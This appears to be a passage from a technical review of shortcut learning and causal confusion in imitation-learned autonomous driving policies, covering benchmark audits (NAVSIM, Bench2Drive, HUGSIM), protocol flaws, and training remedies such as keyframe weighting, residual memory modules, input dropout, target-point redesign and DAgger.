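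Without cameras, the Bench2Drive models often failed to set off. Löwens and colleagues had to make them select the path with the most progress, which raised the driving score from 26.6 to 34.7 with memories and from 0.5 to 11.6 with ego status alone. This looks like the inertia problem, though staying put is also reasonable for a car with no view of the traffic.

RealEngine separates the effect of replanning from that of longer drives. In its open-loop test on 14 NAVSIM scenes, models that relied on ego status scored about as well as models that used cameras (87.1 against 86.6). When the models drove the same scenes in closed loop for equally short periods, the ego-status models scored 16 points lower than the camera models. After the first step in closed loop, the ego status reflects the model's own driving instead of the human's.

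In the safety tests, which insert extra vehicles, planners using memories did worse than those using only ego status. Perhaps having information about the road makes a planner more likely to hit a vehicle it cannot see. With only 21 of these tests, the difference could also be due to chance.

HUGSIM's results are harder to interpret. It is closed-loop and its drives are long, yet the memory-based model scored within about four points of the camera-based one. Löwens and colleagues note that its 87 nuScenes scenarios come from only 12 routes, most of them straight. That is consistent with the small gap on the easiest scenarios, where the camera-based model scored 84.6 and the memory-based model 83.6. On the rest, even the camera-based model scored poorly, so the gap may be small partly because neither model can handle the vehicles that the benchmark inserts. According to Gao and colleagues,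 81% of all HUGSIM scenarios have inserted vehicles, and in a quarter of them one steers to hit the model's car. A replay of the human's drive, which cannot react, scores 0.88 without such vehicles and 0.15 with them.

### Permitting a shortcut and using one

The audit shows that a model can score highly on NAVSIM without seeing the current traffic. It does not show that camera-based DrivoR ignores the traffic, because MemoryDrivoR is a different model, retrained to work without current images. In the RealEngine safety tests, DrivoR scored 25.7 points higher with cameras than MemoryDrivoR did with memories, which it could hardly have done without responding to the inserted vehicles. A model could reach 94 points on NAVSIM either by watching the traffic or by extending the human's last action, and the score would not distinguish the two.

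Blanking DrivoR's cameras without retraining it, as Li and colleagues did with VAD, would test more directly what information DrivoR uses. A model may fail on blank images only because they are unlike anything in its training data, so altering individual road users is more informative.

Löwens and colleagues tested whether DrivoR, which is camera-based, might have memorised locations, since the training and test drives in these benchmarks cover many of the same places. When they removed Pittsburgh from the NAVSIM training data and tested only on Pittsburgh, the score rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7. When they removed two towns from Bench2Drive's training data and tested on those towns, the success rate rose from 24.1% to 27.7%. Memorised locations are therefore unlikely to explain DrivoR's scores, and testing in new cities would not remove the shortcut, because the model can still infer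 the layout of an unfamiliar road from camera images and what the human was doing from the ego status.

### Errors in Bench2Drive's protocol

Closed-loop scores can mislead for more mundane reasons. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) examined how Bench2Drive computes its scores and passes a model's decisions to the car.

Its comfort score divides each drive into one-second segments and counts those in which acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and turning stay within set limits. A stationary car meets every limit, but a moving car almost never does because of programming errors, such as comparing a turning rate in degrees with a limit in radians. Across eight models, the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with time spent standing still. VAD scored as the most comfortable and stood still 48% of the time. A car stuck at a green light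 because of the inertia problem would keep scoring as comfortable. *Comfortably Stuck* proposes measuring comfort over equal distances instead, which cuts the correlation to 0.06.

A second problem is that Bench2Drive's standard controller doesn't always steer by the model's planned path, which affects the driving score. The controller also computes the angle towards the next target point on the route, and under certain conditions it steers by that angle instead. In some scenarios it did so in more than half of all frames. The researchers switched this off and reran two models on a ten-route subset that developers often use. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's stayed at about 52.

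They also tested a rule that ignores all sensors, holds a speed of 5 metres per second and steers towards the target point. It scored 48.6, within five points of both models under the standard protocol. This shortcut needs no learning because the benchmark's own controller was doing much of UniAD's steering. Only those two of the eight models use the standard controller, so the finding does not apply to the stronger ones.

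The test also placed the target points too far from the car. In training they lay about 5 metres ahead, but in the test UniAD received points at a median distance of 65 metres. Moving them closer raised UniAD's score from 19.8 to 26.1 and VAD's from 52.5 to 59.3. These gains are uncertain because they were measured on only ten routes, but a distribution shift introduced by the test may explain part of what looks like a policy's failure to generalise.

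### Models that fail simple turns

Gao and colleagues tested models on a basic manoeuvre, the right-angle turn at a junction. They took 269 turns from HUGSIM and two newer simulators that also reconstruct real drives, NVIDIA's AlpaSim and a benchmark called Odyssey. A model passes if it makes the turn without causing a collision, leaving the road or stalling, even if it runs a red light.

| Model | NAVSIM v1 score | Turns passed, AlpaSim | Turns passed, Odyssey | Turns passed, HUGSIM |
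|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | – | 66% | 28% | 42% |
| UniAD | – | 4% | 9% | 57% |
| Replay of the human's drive | 94.6 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

On NAVSIM's own turn samples, under a stricter rule, the four models with a NAVSIM score succeed 86–95% of the time. In about half of those samples, the car is already turning at the start, and practically every model continues the turn. The command, which comes from the recorded future, gives the correct direction in 97% of samples. If a model wrongly plans to go straight at the start of a turn, it usually stays on the road for the four scored seconds and scores almost as well as if it had turned.

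In closed loop, the most common failure was leaving the road. Traffic had little to do with the failures, since the car hit no other vehicle in nine out of ten failed turns. To find the cause, Gao and colleagues started HUGSIM turns from eight slightly different positions and speeds. The same model often passed from one start and failed from another. The approaches looked alike, but the failing car's heading drifted inside the junction.

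They then rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to the junction. This made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed, provided the rotation was towards each model's weaker side. Shifting the car sideways by 5 centimetres made almost no difference. In the opposite experiment, they took 71 failed turns and rotated each new plan by the car's current heading error, typically a degree or two. This rescued 36 of the turns, while rotations of the same size in a random direction rescued three.

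This is mostly evidence of compounding errors. Inside AlpaSim junctions, garage's plan left a one-metre corridor around the human's path on only 2–3% of frames when it started from the human's own positions, but on 12% when it started from positions it had reached itself. The result fits the view of Spencer and colleagues that policies fail because they reach states the recordings do not cover, and it can be explained without a misleading cue. However, a policy that copied its own recent turning would also correct its heading too little, and Gao and colleagues leave open why the corrections fall short.

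Their training experiment supports the same interpretation. They further trained the lane-keeping model of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, on recordings of human driving. Its pass rate on AlpaSim rose from 19% to 51%. A second stage, which used DAgger and added rules for speed, raised it to 76%. Without the DAgger examples, which come from the model's own driving, its pass rate on turns was 9 to 15 percentage points lower on each of the three benchmarks.

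Good performance on one simulator did not reliably predict good performance on the others. Models whose developers had trained or tested them on one of the three benchmarks passed an average of 64% of turns on that benchmark and 36% on the other two.

### The highest closed-loop scores

TFv6, which uses cameras and a laser scanner, had the best Bench2Drive results in a comparison in *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026), with a driving score of 94.7 and success on 82.1% of routes. The same group reran it for *Comfortably Stuck* and got 94.5 and 85.9%. PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner that reads the exact state of the scene from the simulator, reached 96.6 and 91.2%, so there is little room left for higher scores on this benchmark.

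TFv6 learned by imitation, without an explicit causal model. Its expert was a version of PDM-Lite that could use only what the learner's cameras can see, which avoids the problem of the hidden tail light. Models that imitated Bench2Drive's unrestricted standard expert reached at most 89.2 and 73.2%. The models and the recordings also differ in other ways, so the restriction cannot account for all of the difference in scores.

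It is uncertain whether TFv6 would do as well outside CARLA. Gao and colleagues did not include it in their turning tests, and they used no CARLA benchmarks because a policy can overfit to the simulator's computer-game images and its few scripted scenes.

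## Training changes that weaken shortcuts without a causal model

TFv6 got its high Bench2Drive scores by imitation alone, without information about which parts of a scene cause which actions. Other researchers have also tried to weaken shortcuts by changing only the training. They have hidden some inputs, weighted some frames more heavily, and trained the network to predict additional outputs. Any of these changes can make driving worse, because the inputs that make copying possible, chiefly speed and past frames, also contain information a driver needs.

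### Removing traces of the previous action

In 2020, Wen and colleagues tried to remove information about the previous action from a policy's internal representation. The policy's encoder turns recent observations into a list of numbers, the embedding $e_t$, and its decoder turns the embedding into an action. A third network, the adversary, predicts the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from the embedding, and training rewards the encoder for making that prediction less accurate.

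Taken literally, this would remove too much. In the traffic light example, the previous action is also the right action on 299 of the 300 frames, so an embedding with no trace of the previous action could hold hardly any trace of the right one. Wen and colleagues therefore also give the adversary the current action, $a_t$. The encoder then tries to maximise

$$H(a_{t-1} \mid e_t, a_t)$$

which is the uncertainty that remains about the previous action once the current one is known. Take a frame in the middle of the wait. The adversary knows that the driver is braking now, guesses that the driver was braking a moment ago, and is right whatever the embedding contains, so the encoder gains nothing by removing information. On the frame where the driver pulls away, the adversary would wrongly guess that the driver was already accelerating. An embedding that reveals the earlier braking would correct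 that guess, so this is the information that training removes.

The method also has an information bottleneck, which adds noise to the embedding and penalises the encoder for each bit of information it passes on. The table gives average rewards on the six simulated robots, whose policies received two successive sets of joint positions but no velocities. Both adversarial versions include the bottleneck.

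| Robot | Plain cloning | Adversary without the current action | Adversary with the current action | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,750 | 1,629 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 795 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 293 | 322 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 565 | 607 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −64 | −55 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2D | 592 | 1,310 | 1,296 | 2,428 |

On Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper, removing all information about the previous action helped little or did harm, and nearly all the gain came from giving the adversary the current action. Giving it the current action made little difference on the other three robots. Even this selective version lost information that helps predict the expert. On Hopper, without the bottleneck, its error on recorded actions was about ten times that of plain cloning, but it earned more than twice the reward.

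The bottleneck alone, with no adversary, did as well as the full method on HalfCheetah (1,260) and achieved most of its gain on Ant (2,030). The bottleneck penalty limits how much information the policy takes from its inputs, without using any information about which variable is the nuisance.

The adversarial method has not carried over to driving. Wen and colleagues found no significant improvement when the observations were images, and in two later CARLA studies its success rate was within a few percentage points of that of plain behaviour cloning.

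### Giving more weight to frames where the action changes

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, left the inputs alone and changed how much each frame counts. They argue that training will favour copying whenever the share of frames on which the action changes is smaller than the prediction error of the policy that drives best. In the traffic light example those figures are 0.33% and 2%. Lowering the second figure would take a better network or cleaner data, but engineers can raise the first by weighting:

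1. Train a small network to predict each action from the preceding actions alone, without any images.
2. Record its squared error on every frame. The error is close to zero while the driver continues as before, and jumps when the driver reacts to something.
3. Give the frames with the largest errors extra weight, and train the driving policy on the weighted loss.

Suppose the frame where the driver pulls away gets a weight of $w$ and the other 299 frames keep a weight of 1. Copying then has a total weighted error of $w$. The lamp-reading policy's six mistakes add up to 6 if they all fall on ordinary frames, so reading the lamp has the lower error whenever $w$ is above 6. The policy keeps every input, and the extra computation took less than 15 minutes on the largest dataset.

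It matters which frames get more weight in training. Wen and colleagues also tried boosting, a standard technique that gives more weight to the frames the policy gets wrong, and the resulting policy completed only 3% of its drives.

Putting too much weight on changes in the driver's actions makes the policy fit ordinary driving badly. At very high weights, it sometimes could not follow its lane. Wen and colleagues also warn that the method could give high weight to errors in the recordings, since a driver's random twitch is as hard to predict from past actions as a reaction to a pedestrian.

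### Why one frame beat seven

They tested the method on NoCrash's dense traffic, using the 100 hours of recordings from the 2019 study. All the policies had the speed-prediction branch, and they received the car's speed in one set of tests but not in another. The figures are the percentage of drives completed, with the standard deviation.

| Training method | Speed given | Speed withheld |
|---|---|---|
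| One frame, plain cloning | 42.7 ± 8.7 | 9.2 ± 2.4 |
| Seven frames, plain cloning | 33.0 ± 4.2 | 25.7 ± 1.0 |
| Seven frames, extra weight on changes | 43.4 ± 0.8 | 36.8 ± 5.8 |
| Seven frames, adversary | 35.7 ± 3.6 | 27.4 ± 4.1 |
| Seven frames, past frames randomly dropped | 34.0 ± 2.6 | 25.3 ± 5.4 |
| Seven frames, DAgger with 120,000 expert labels | 35.2 ± 3.1 | 28.3 ± 3.5 |

When the policies received the speed, adding six extra frames made plain cloning worse, as several earlier studies had found. The difference was 10 points, which is less than two standard errors with only three trained networks per method, so it would be weak evidence on its own. When the policies did not receive the speed, the single-frame policy almost stopped working, and adding the extra frames nearly tripled the success rate.

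Given this reversal, the repeated finding that a policy drives better without its history need not mean that past frames are mostly a source of misleading cues. On these fairly quiet roads, the main thing a single image lacks is the car's own speed, which the standard input supplies separately. The extra frames then add little except another way of recovering the previous action. A benchmark like this one cannot show whether a policy uses history well, because it hardly rewards doing so. Wen and colleagues make the same point and call for tests with busier roads and less predictable traffic.

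The table also shows how useful speed is as an input. The best policy without it completed fewer drives than a plain single-frame policy with it, although the difference is within the margin of error. Removing the speedometer to prevent inertia would therefore not be worthwhile in this setting.

Weighting the changes was the only remedy that clearly helped in both columns, but when speed was available it just brought the seven-frame policy back level with the single-frame one. Part of its advantage over DAgger in success may come from driving style, because DAgger's policy drove faster (18.5 km/h against 14.9) and had more collisions (60 against 43).

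### A memory trained on changes of action

*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) splits the network in two. One half, the memory module, receives all seven frames and learns to predict the *action residual*, which is the current action minus the previous one. The other half outputs the action, using only the current image and the memory module's internal features. During training, the error in the final action does not adjust the memory module, because this could gradually turn the module into another route for copying.

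In the traffic light example, the residual is zero on every frame but one. Repeating the previous action is no help in predicting it, whereas the lamp turning green is. More formally, Chuang and colleagues want the memory features $m_t$ to contain as much information as possible about the current action beyond what the previous action already gives. With $r_t = a_t - a_{t-1}$, they prove that

$$I(m_t; a_t \mid a_{t-1}) \ge H(r_t \mid a_{t-1}) - H(r_t \mid m_t)$$

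The first term on the right depends only on the data. Training the memory to predict the residual lowers the second term, which raises the guaranteed minimum. The features may still contain information about the previous action, and Chuang and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Knowing that the car was braking even helps slightly in predicting the residual, since only a braking car can switch from brake to throttle.

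In tests without the speed reading, plain cloning from seven frames succeeded on an average of 34.1 out of 100 drives in dense traffic in the training town and weather. Extra weight on changes raised this to 41.9, and the memory module raised it to 52.0. In dense traffic in the new town, the average number of successes rose from 15.3 to 25.7.

These gains are larger than those of the earlier methods, but the paper's own comparisons cast doubt on the explanation. When the researchers trained the memory module to predict the current action instead of the residual, the policy still succeeded 41.3 times. When they trained it to predict the previous action, the cue they wanted to remove, it succeeded 47.0 times. With three trained networks per version, the difference between 47.0 and 52.0 could be due to chance. Much of the improvement may therefore come from dividing the network into two halves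 with separate training signals, whatever the memory half predicts.

They also tested whether the policies were copying. They took frames in which the car was moving and the policy chose to keep driving, and replaced all the past frames with copies of the current one, as if the car had been standing still. The road ahead was the same, so a policy that responds to the scene should still have driven on. Plain cloning stopped in 40.9% of cases, the policy with extra weight on changes in 23.0%, and the one with the memory module in 16.2%. This test changes the input itself, which the 2019 inertia study did not do, and is much better evidence of copying than a count of stuck cars. It probably overstates copying somewhat, because a history in which nothing moves also misrepresents the other traffic.

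The memory module loses useful information. When Chuang and colleagues used only the memory module's output to drive, the car failed on every drive. The full policy works because the other half of the network still receives the current image.

### Dropping inputs and guiding attention

Random dropout is simpler. It withholds an input at random during training so that the network cannot depend on it completely, and at test time the network receives every input. Dropping past frames did not improve the CARLA policies in the table above. It removes information about the movement of other vehicles along with the policy's own previous action, and the policy can still copy that action whenever the frames are present.

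Object-aware regularisation, by Park and colleagues, hides whole objects during training. A separate network first gives each patch of the image one of a limited set of codes, and patches that show the same kind of thing tend to share a code. Training then picks a code at random and hides every patch that has it. Dropping scattered pixels would leave a planted digit readable, but this method sometimes removes the digit completely. It sometimes removes the ball or the paddle too, but because the choice is random, the policy can still learn from them in other examples. On the Atari games with the planted digit, the method beat both plain cloning and the method of de Haan and colleagues. It suits video games with a few flat, distinct objects, but street scenes are harder to divide up this way.

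Dropout can also target ego status. Cheng and colleagues used it this way in 2023 with planTF, a planner they tested on nuPlan. When planTF received more readings of the car's own motion, it predicted recorded driving better but drove worse. They therefore treated readings such as speed, acceleration and steering angle as separate inputs and dropped each one at random during training. Unlike deleting the readings permanently, this lets the planner use its speed to work out how hard to brake.

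The state-aware method of Cultrera and colleagues, also from 2023, keeps the speed input but makes it less reliable. During training, the method alters the speed reading so that similar scenes and actions occur with different speeds, and the network also learns to predict whether the car should stop or go. They report a large reduction in inertia. Altering the reading weakens the link between low speed and staying still, but changes that are too large must also weaken the legitimate link between speed and braking distance.

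Human gaze adds information that reweighting the recordings cannot. In GABRIL, Banayeeanzade and colleagues tracked where people looked as they drove in CARLA, and added a training penalty for strong network responses to other parts of the image. The trained policy does not need gaze data to drive. A driver who watches a pedestrian and ignores a billboard is in effect labelling causes without a causal graph. The labels are imperfect because people notice things in their peripheral vision without looking at them, and often look at things that don't affect their driving. Gaze data is also expensive to collect, and the CARLA set is small.

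The planted-icon experiment in CARLA used a similar penalty, with a vision-language model in place of human gaze. Guiding attention this way improved the policy's driving overall but did little to reduce its reliance on the icons.

### The target-point shortcut

*Hidden Biases of End to End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) identifies a shortcut that does not involve the past. Policies that receive a target point learn to steer towards it, which helps them recover from their own steering errors even though the recordings contain few examples of such drift. If the car drifts to the right, the next point on the route appears further to the left, and steering towards it brings the car back.

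The same behaviour is dangerous when something blocks the direct line to the target point. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) describe a policy that steered hard towards a target point in the next lane and ignored the traffic and obstacles in between. This happened in clear weather on open roads, so poor visibility could not explain it. When the point was far away or in an unusual position, such as behind the car in a roundabout, the planned path became unusable.

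*Hidden Biases* had led researchers to attribute the bias towards the target point to weak scene features. Nguyen and colleagues found that the bias persists with stronger features, and they attribute it to how the point enters the network. In TFv5, the predecessor of TFv6, a large transformer first planned from the scene, and a small recurrent network then adjusted the path using the target point. The recurrent network had little capacity to weigh the point against the scene, so the point tended to override the scene. A separate output set the car's speed without using the point. Once the car had left the route, it could therefore turn sharply towards the point at the wrong speed for the turn.

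Three changes were added one at a time, keeping the earlier ones, with 40 hours of CARLA recordings. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about 2 km each, much longer than Bench2Drive's.

| Version | Driving score, Longest6 v2 | Driving score, Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| TFv5 with the original expert | 22.5 ± 4.4 | 83.6 ± 0.3 |
| New expert, limited to what the learner can perceive | 34.1 ± 1.5 | 84.9 ± 0.5 |
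| Small recurrent network removed, target point enters alongside the scene | 40.7 ± 2.9 | 87.3 ± 0.5 |
| Three target points instead of one | 42.1 ± 0.8 | 89.3 ± 0.5 |

On the long routes, changing the expert produced the largest gain, with the same network and amount of data. Nguyen and colleagues restricted the original expert, PDM-Lite, to road users and traffic lights that the camera could see in the prevailing light and weather. They also made it drive more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and brake for nearby hazards even when an exact forecast would show that it could narrowly avoid them.

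Restricting the expert's information leaves the learner's inputs unchanged, and the expert drove about as well as before. Both experts scored 73 on Longest6 v2, although the restricted one completed 93% of the route distance instead of 100%. However, the method relies on a rule-based expert in a simulator, and researchers cannot stop a human driver from noticing things that the camera misses.

The two changes to the target points made most kinds of error rarer, but the car left its route more often because it no longer steered back towards the next point after going astray. The shortcut had been compensating for distribution shift. Nguyen and colleagues propose using DAgger or reinforcement learning instead, so that the policy learns to recover using its view of the road.

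### The KE:SAI recipe

KE:SAI's November 2026 recipe addresses both the speed and target-point shortcuts by withholding each input until the network has learned something better to rely on. The policy has 68 million parameters and is trained only on about 1,800 hours of public driving data, most of it from real cars. Training takes less than a day on one machine with eight GPUs.

| Stage | What the network learns | New input |
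|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | To label the road layout and draw boxes around objects, seen from above | Current camera image and the one from a second earlier |
| Midtraining | To plan a path, choosing a branch at each fork from the scene alone | The car's speed |
| Posttraining | To follow the intended route, with the image-processing part of the network frozen | Up to three target points |

In pretraining there is no action to predict, so copying doesn't help and the network has to represent the road and the traffic. The planner and the speed reading are added together in midtraining, so the planner never has to plan without knowing its speed. The scene representation learned in pretraining protects it from the shortcut. The 2019 speed-prediction branch worked on the same principle.

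Posttraining drops each of the three target points with a probability of 91%. If the drops are independent, all three are missing from 75% of the examples (0.91³), where the planner has to drive from the scene. About 22% of the examples contain one point, 2% contain two, and fewer than one in a thousand contain all three. The points appear often enough for the planner to learn which branch of a fork to take, but too rarely for it to depend on them.

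Without target points, the recordings appear contradictory because some drivers go left and others go right at the same fork. A planner trained to minimise the average error would produce a path between the two branches. KE:SAI therefore uses a diffusion planner, which refines random noise into one plausible path and so can follow a single branch. Jaeger and colleagues found that averaging can also help, because a policy that is uncertain whether to stop or continue may average the two and slow down, which prevents some collisions.

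KE:SAI found that, with the same amount of computation, training the planner first without target points and then with them worked better than providing them from the start. It lists the diffusion planner, the target-point dropout and the second camera frame as the other important parts, and publishes a log of more than 50 experiments. Using the same weights on all six benchmarks, the finished policy performed about as well as the best published policies that learn only by imitating people and are not tuned for a particular benchmark. In the AlpaSim simulator, it did better than NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, which learned from 80,000 hours of driving.

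Those scores show that the recipe works as a whole, but they don't measure copying. KE:SAI includes a second frame because a single image doesn't show how other vehicles are moving, but that frame could in principle also reveal the car's previous action. A test with frozen past frames, like that of Chuang and colleagues, would help check for copying.

LEAD and KE:SAI both give the network less to gain from heading straight for the next target point, although LEAD gives the policy more points and KE:SAI hides most of them. LEAD's CARLA routes require lane changes that a single point does not specify, so extra points remove the need to guess. KE:SAI makes sure that the planner can already drive before it sees any points.

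### Compressing the scene

Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, found a shortcut in how driving models represent the scene. Many models convert their camera images into a top-down grid of features, and the planner can use any cell. A finer grid helps the model detect objects, but it also gives the planner more cells from which it can learn accidental patterns, such as a landmark that happened to stand where the expert braked.

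Their remedy reduces the planner's input. They mask the cells furthest to the left and right, then merge square patches of the remaining cells. They measure success on Bench2Drive and the average distance between the planned path and the expert's.

| What the planner receives | Number of features | Success rate | Distance from the expert's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 10,000 | 36.4% | 1.45 m |
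| Sides masked, only during the test | 6,000 | 41.4% | 1.45 m |
| Sides masked in training and test | 6,000 | 42.0% | 1.53 m |
| Masked, 2 × 2 patches merged | 1,500 | 48.2% | 1.43 m |
| Masked, 4 × 4 patches merged | 375 | 57.4% | 1.43 m |
| Masked, 5 × 5 patches merged | 240 | 40.9% | 1.73 m |

The success rate rose by 21 points while the open-loop error hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at prediction error would have seen no reason to compress the grid. The second row uses the same trained planner as the first. It drove better when the researchers stopped it from using the sides of the grid, so the information it had learned to use from there was probably making its driving worse. But the difference is only about 11 routes out of 220.

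Compression began to remove useful information at 240 features (last row), where both driving and prediction got much worse. Holtz and colleagues also warn that their mask suits CARLA's maps, and that fast motorway driving needs a longer view. On NAVSIM's real recordings, compression made much less difference. Merging patches raised the score by 1.0 point and masking raised it by 0.7.

They blame causal confusion because the uncompressed planner's attention often landed on distant or hidden places. Attention is weak evidence for this, since in one of their examples the planner attended strongly to a red traffic light and drove through it anyway. Limiting the planner's input could also have helped by reducing ordinary overfitting, much as the information bottleneck did for Wen's simulated robots. Neither method requires knowing which cue is misleading.

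### When more data helps

Holtz and colleagues used the compressed grid in a model called BevAD, which has a diffusion planner and learns only by imitation. With additional training routes, its success rate on Bench2Drive rose from 55.3% to 72.7%. That is well below TFv6's rate, but BevAD uses only cameras and has a simpler training scheme.

The diffusion planner's success rose at a steady rate across five training sets, each about twice as large as the one before. An otherwise similar planner that outputs a single best estimate improved more slowly after about 8,000 scenes, in line with earlier studies in which closed-loop gains levelled off. Some skills, such as moving out of the way of an emergency vehicle approaching from behind, appeared only with more data.

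This result appears to contradict the 2019 study, in which ten times as much data made the car get stuck more often, but the two studies added very different data. The 2019 study kept recording in one small town, so most of its extra hours repeated familiar streets and long waits. Holtz and colleagues added up to 8,000 short routes across all of CARLA's towns, and each route included a staged event that the expert had to handle. Their extra data therefore contained new situations and many more moments in which the right action changes. The diffusion planner cannot fully explain the improvement, because the planner that outputs a single estimate also kept improving, though more slowly.

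The tests also differed. In 2019 the harm appeared almost entirely in a new town with new weather, whereas BevAD's training routes cover the same towns as Bench2Drive's test routes. BevAD's results therefore show that varied data can help a cloned policy in towns it was trained in, but they do not show whether it would get stuck somewhere unfamiliar.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a harder test in Town13, a large CARLA town with routes averaging 12.4 km. TFv6 scored 14.7 on a distance-adjusted driving score when its training data included Town13, and 4.0 when it didn't. The rule-based expert scored 58.5. The long routes partly explain the low scores, since they give errors more time to build up. But the drop from 14.7 to 4.0 comes from the unfamiliar town, and it remains after all of LEAD's improvements to the expert and the target points.

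BevAD's remaining failures also suggest that it still relies on some shortcuts. It ran a red light in 19% of its unsuccessful drives, or about 11 of the 220 routes. In one case, it stopped for pedestrians and drove off once they had crossed, although the light was still red. Holtz and colleagues suspect causal confusion, which is plausible because drivers can usually go once a crossing is clear. BevAD also missed exits and lane changes, because it receives only commands such as "change lane" and responds to them too weakly. They write that target points would probably fix this but would make the car depend on knowing its exact position. They suggest addressing the suspected causal confusion with reinforcement learning or the general knowledge of a vision-language model.

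## Training on the policy's own driving, in simulation and from real-road data

Holtz and colleagues suggested reinforcement learning to address the shortcuts that BevAD still relied on. Like DAgger, it lets the policy act during training, which helps against causal confusion even if nobody knows which cue is misleading. When an expert drives, zero speed correlates with not accelerating, because experts mostly stop for good reasons. A learner also stops for bad reasons, so its driving includes situations where the speed is zero but the expert would drive on. Zero speed then no longer predicts what the expert would do, and relying on it produces errors against the expert's labels in DAgger or lowers the policy's reward in reinforcement learning.

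### One round of DAgger for a car that will not restart

Take the 300-frame recording of a stop at a traffic light and the policy that copies the previous action. One round of DAgger goes like this:

1. The policy takes control while the car is waiting. The light turns green, but the car stays where it is for another 30 seconds, or 300 frames.
2. The expert labels those frames without taking over. Every label is "accelerate".
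3. Engineers add the new frames to the recording and retrain the policy on all 600.

Copying the previous action was wrong on one frame of the recording, but it is wrong on all 300 new frames because the policy's previous action was always to brake. Its error on the combined data is 301 out of 600 frames, or 50%. The lamp-reading policy still misreads 2% of frames, so it now has a much lower error than copying.

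The new labels help only if the camera can see the lamp. They can also help less in later rounds, because once the policy drives well, its previous action usually matches what the expert would do next, so new data bring the old correlation back. This is one reason to keep the data from earlier rounds.

The clearest example of this approach comes from policies written as readable programs. *LangProp* (Ishida, Corrado and colleagues, 2024) had a language model write driving programs for CARLA and kept those that best matched an expert's decisions. The programs received exact positions from the simulator instead of camera images, and chose between moving, driving slowly and stopping. Programs trained only on recorded driving often left the car standing still until time ran out. In one run, the researchers traced this to code that returned a target speed of zero whenever the current speed was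 close to zero.

| Training | Driving score on test routes |
|---|---|
| Recorded driving only | 0.0 |
| DAgger | 41.3 |
| DAgger, with penalties for infractions | 61.2 |
| The program's own driving only, with the same penalties | 80.9 |
| The expert | 95.2 |

With DAgger, a program that stood still filled the training data with frames it got wrong, so its ranking fell and another program replaced it. Scores on recorded driving did little to show which programs could drive. This is unusually direct evidence that causal confusion occurs and that DAgger can correct it, but choosing among short programs is much easier than retraining a camera network.

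### DAgger with a camera-based policy

*RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) applied DAgger to SimLingo, a vision-language model that drives in CARLA from a front camera. The expert took over after an infraction or shortly before a collision that braking alone would not prevent. It also took over if the car had stood still for ten seconds when the expert would have moved. Takeovers from a standstill supplied 21.6% of about 51,000 new training samples, but the ten-second trigger doesn't distinguish inertia from other causes of standing still.

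| Driver | Bench2Drive driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SimLingo, as retrained by Zhong and colleagues | 86.6 | 66.4% |
| After ordinary DAgger, with PDM-Lite as the expert | 87.9 | 66.7% |
| After the full method | 90.3 | 73.5% |
| PDM-Lite itself | 97.0 | 92.3% |
| The full method's expert | 93.4 | 81.8% |

Ordinary DAgger, which included the restart examples, added less than one successful route out of 220. Collisions accounted for 78% of the failures that Zhong and colleagues analysed, so inertia was probably not SimLingo's main problem. PDM-Lite's plans were also poor in the seconds before a collision. It mostly brakes along a fixed route, and in about 30% of the frames from those seconds, a short simulation predicted that its plan would still end in a crash.

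The full method uses an expert that can also swerve and responds only to road users within the camera's field of view. This expert drives worse than PDM-Lite but produced a better student. The takeover rule also changed, so the improvement can't be attributed to the expert alone. Removing any one of the wider choice of manoeuvres, the earlier takeovers or the restricted view lowered the success rate to 69–70%.

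The improvement carried over to situations outside the training routes. On Fail2Drive, which pairs familiar scenarios with altered versions, the success rate rose from 55% to 66% on the altered versions and hardly changed on the familiar ones. On the long routes of Longest6 v2, the driving score doubled from 22 to 44. Training on the policy's own driving can therefore improve generalisation without an explicit causal model, but in this study it did so only with a carefully adapted expert.

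### ChauffeurNet: invented mistakes in real recordings

A cheaper approach is to edit recordings so that the car seems to have made a mistake. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) did this at Waymo with 26 million examples, about 60 days of continuous driving. Its policy receives a drawing of the scene from above, showing the map, traffic lights, other road users and the car's own positions over the past eight seconds.

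A network that sees the trail of the car's past positions can learn to copy its past motion, so it might stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down. Bansal and colleagues therefore hid the trail, except for the current position, in half of the training examples. They also discarded recordings in which the car stood still for long periods, which should also reduce inertia, the tendency to stay stopped.

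ChauffeurNet created mistakes by moving the middle of a recorded path by up to half a metre, turning the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitting a smooth path back to the original route. Some of the altered paths hit other vehicles or left the road. Additional loss terms penalised both, so the network could learn from synthetic collisions.

Every version of the policy handled stop signs, red lights and ordinary lanes in simulation. The versions differed more on harder tests, which had 20 variations each. The version with only imitation and the hidden trail hit a parked car about half the time, sometimes got stuck behind it, and never recovered from starting off course. Adding the altered paths let it recover half the time. The final version, which also used the extra losses and ignored the imitation loss on a random half of the examples, recovered every time and hit the parked car 10% of the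 time. It predicted recorded driving less accurately than the simplest version.

Every version had the hidden trail, so these comparisons do not show how much hiding it helped. In a separate test, Bansal and colleagues ran 20 scenarios with and without a stop sign, and another 20 with and without other vehicles, keeping everything else the same. The final policy behaved correctly in all of them, which shows that it responded to the right causes.

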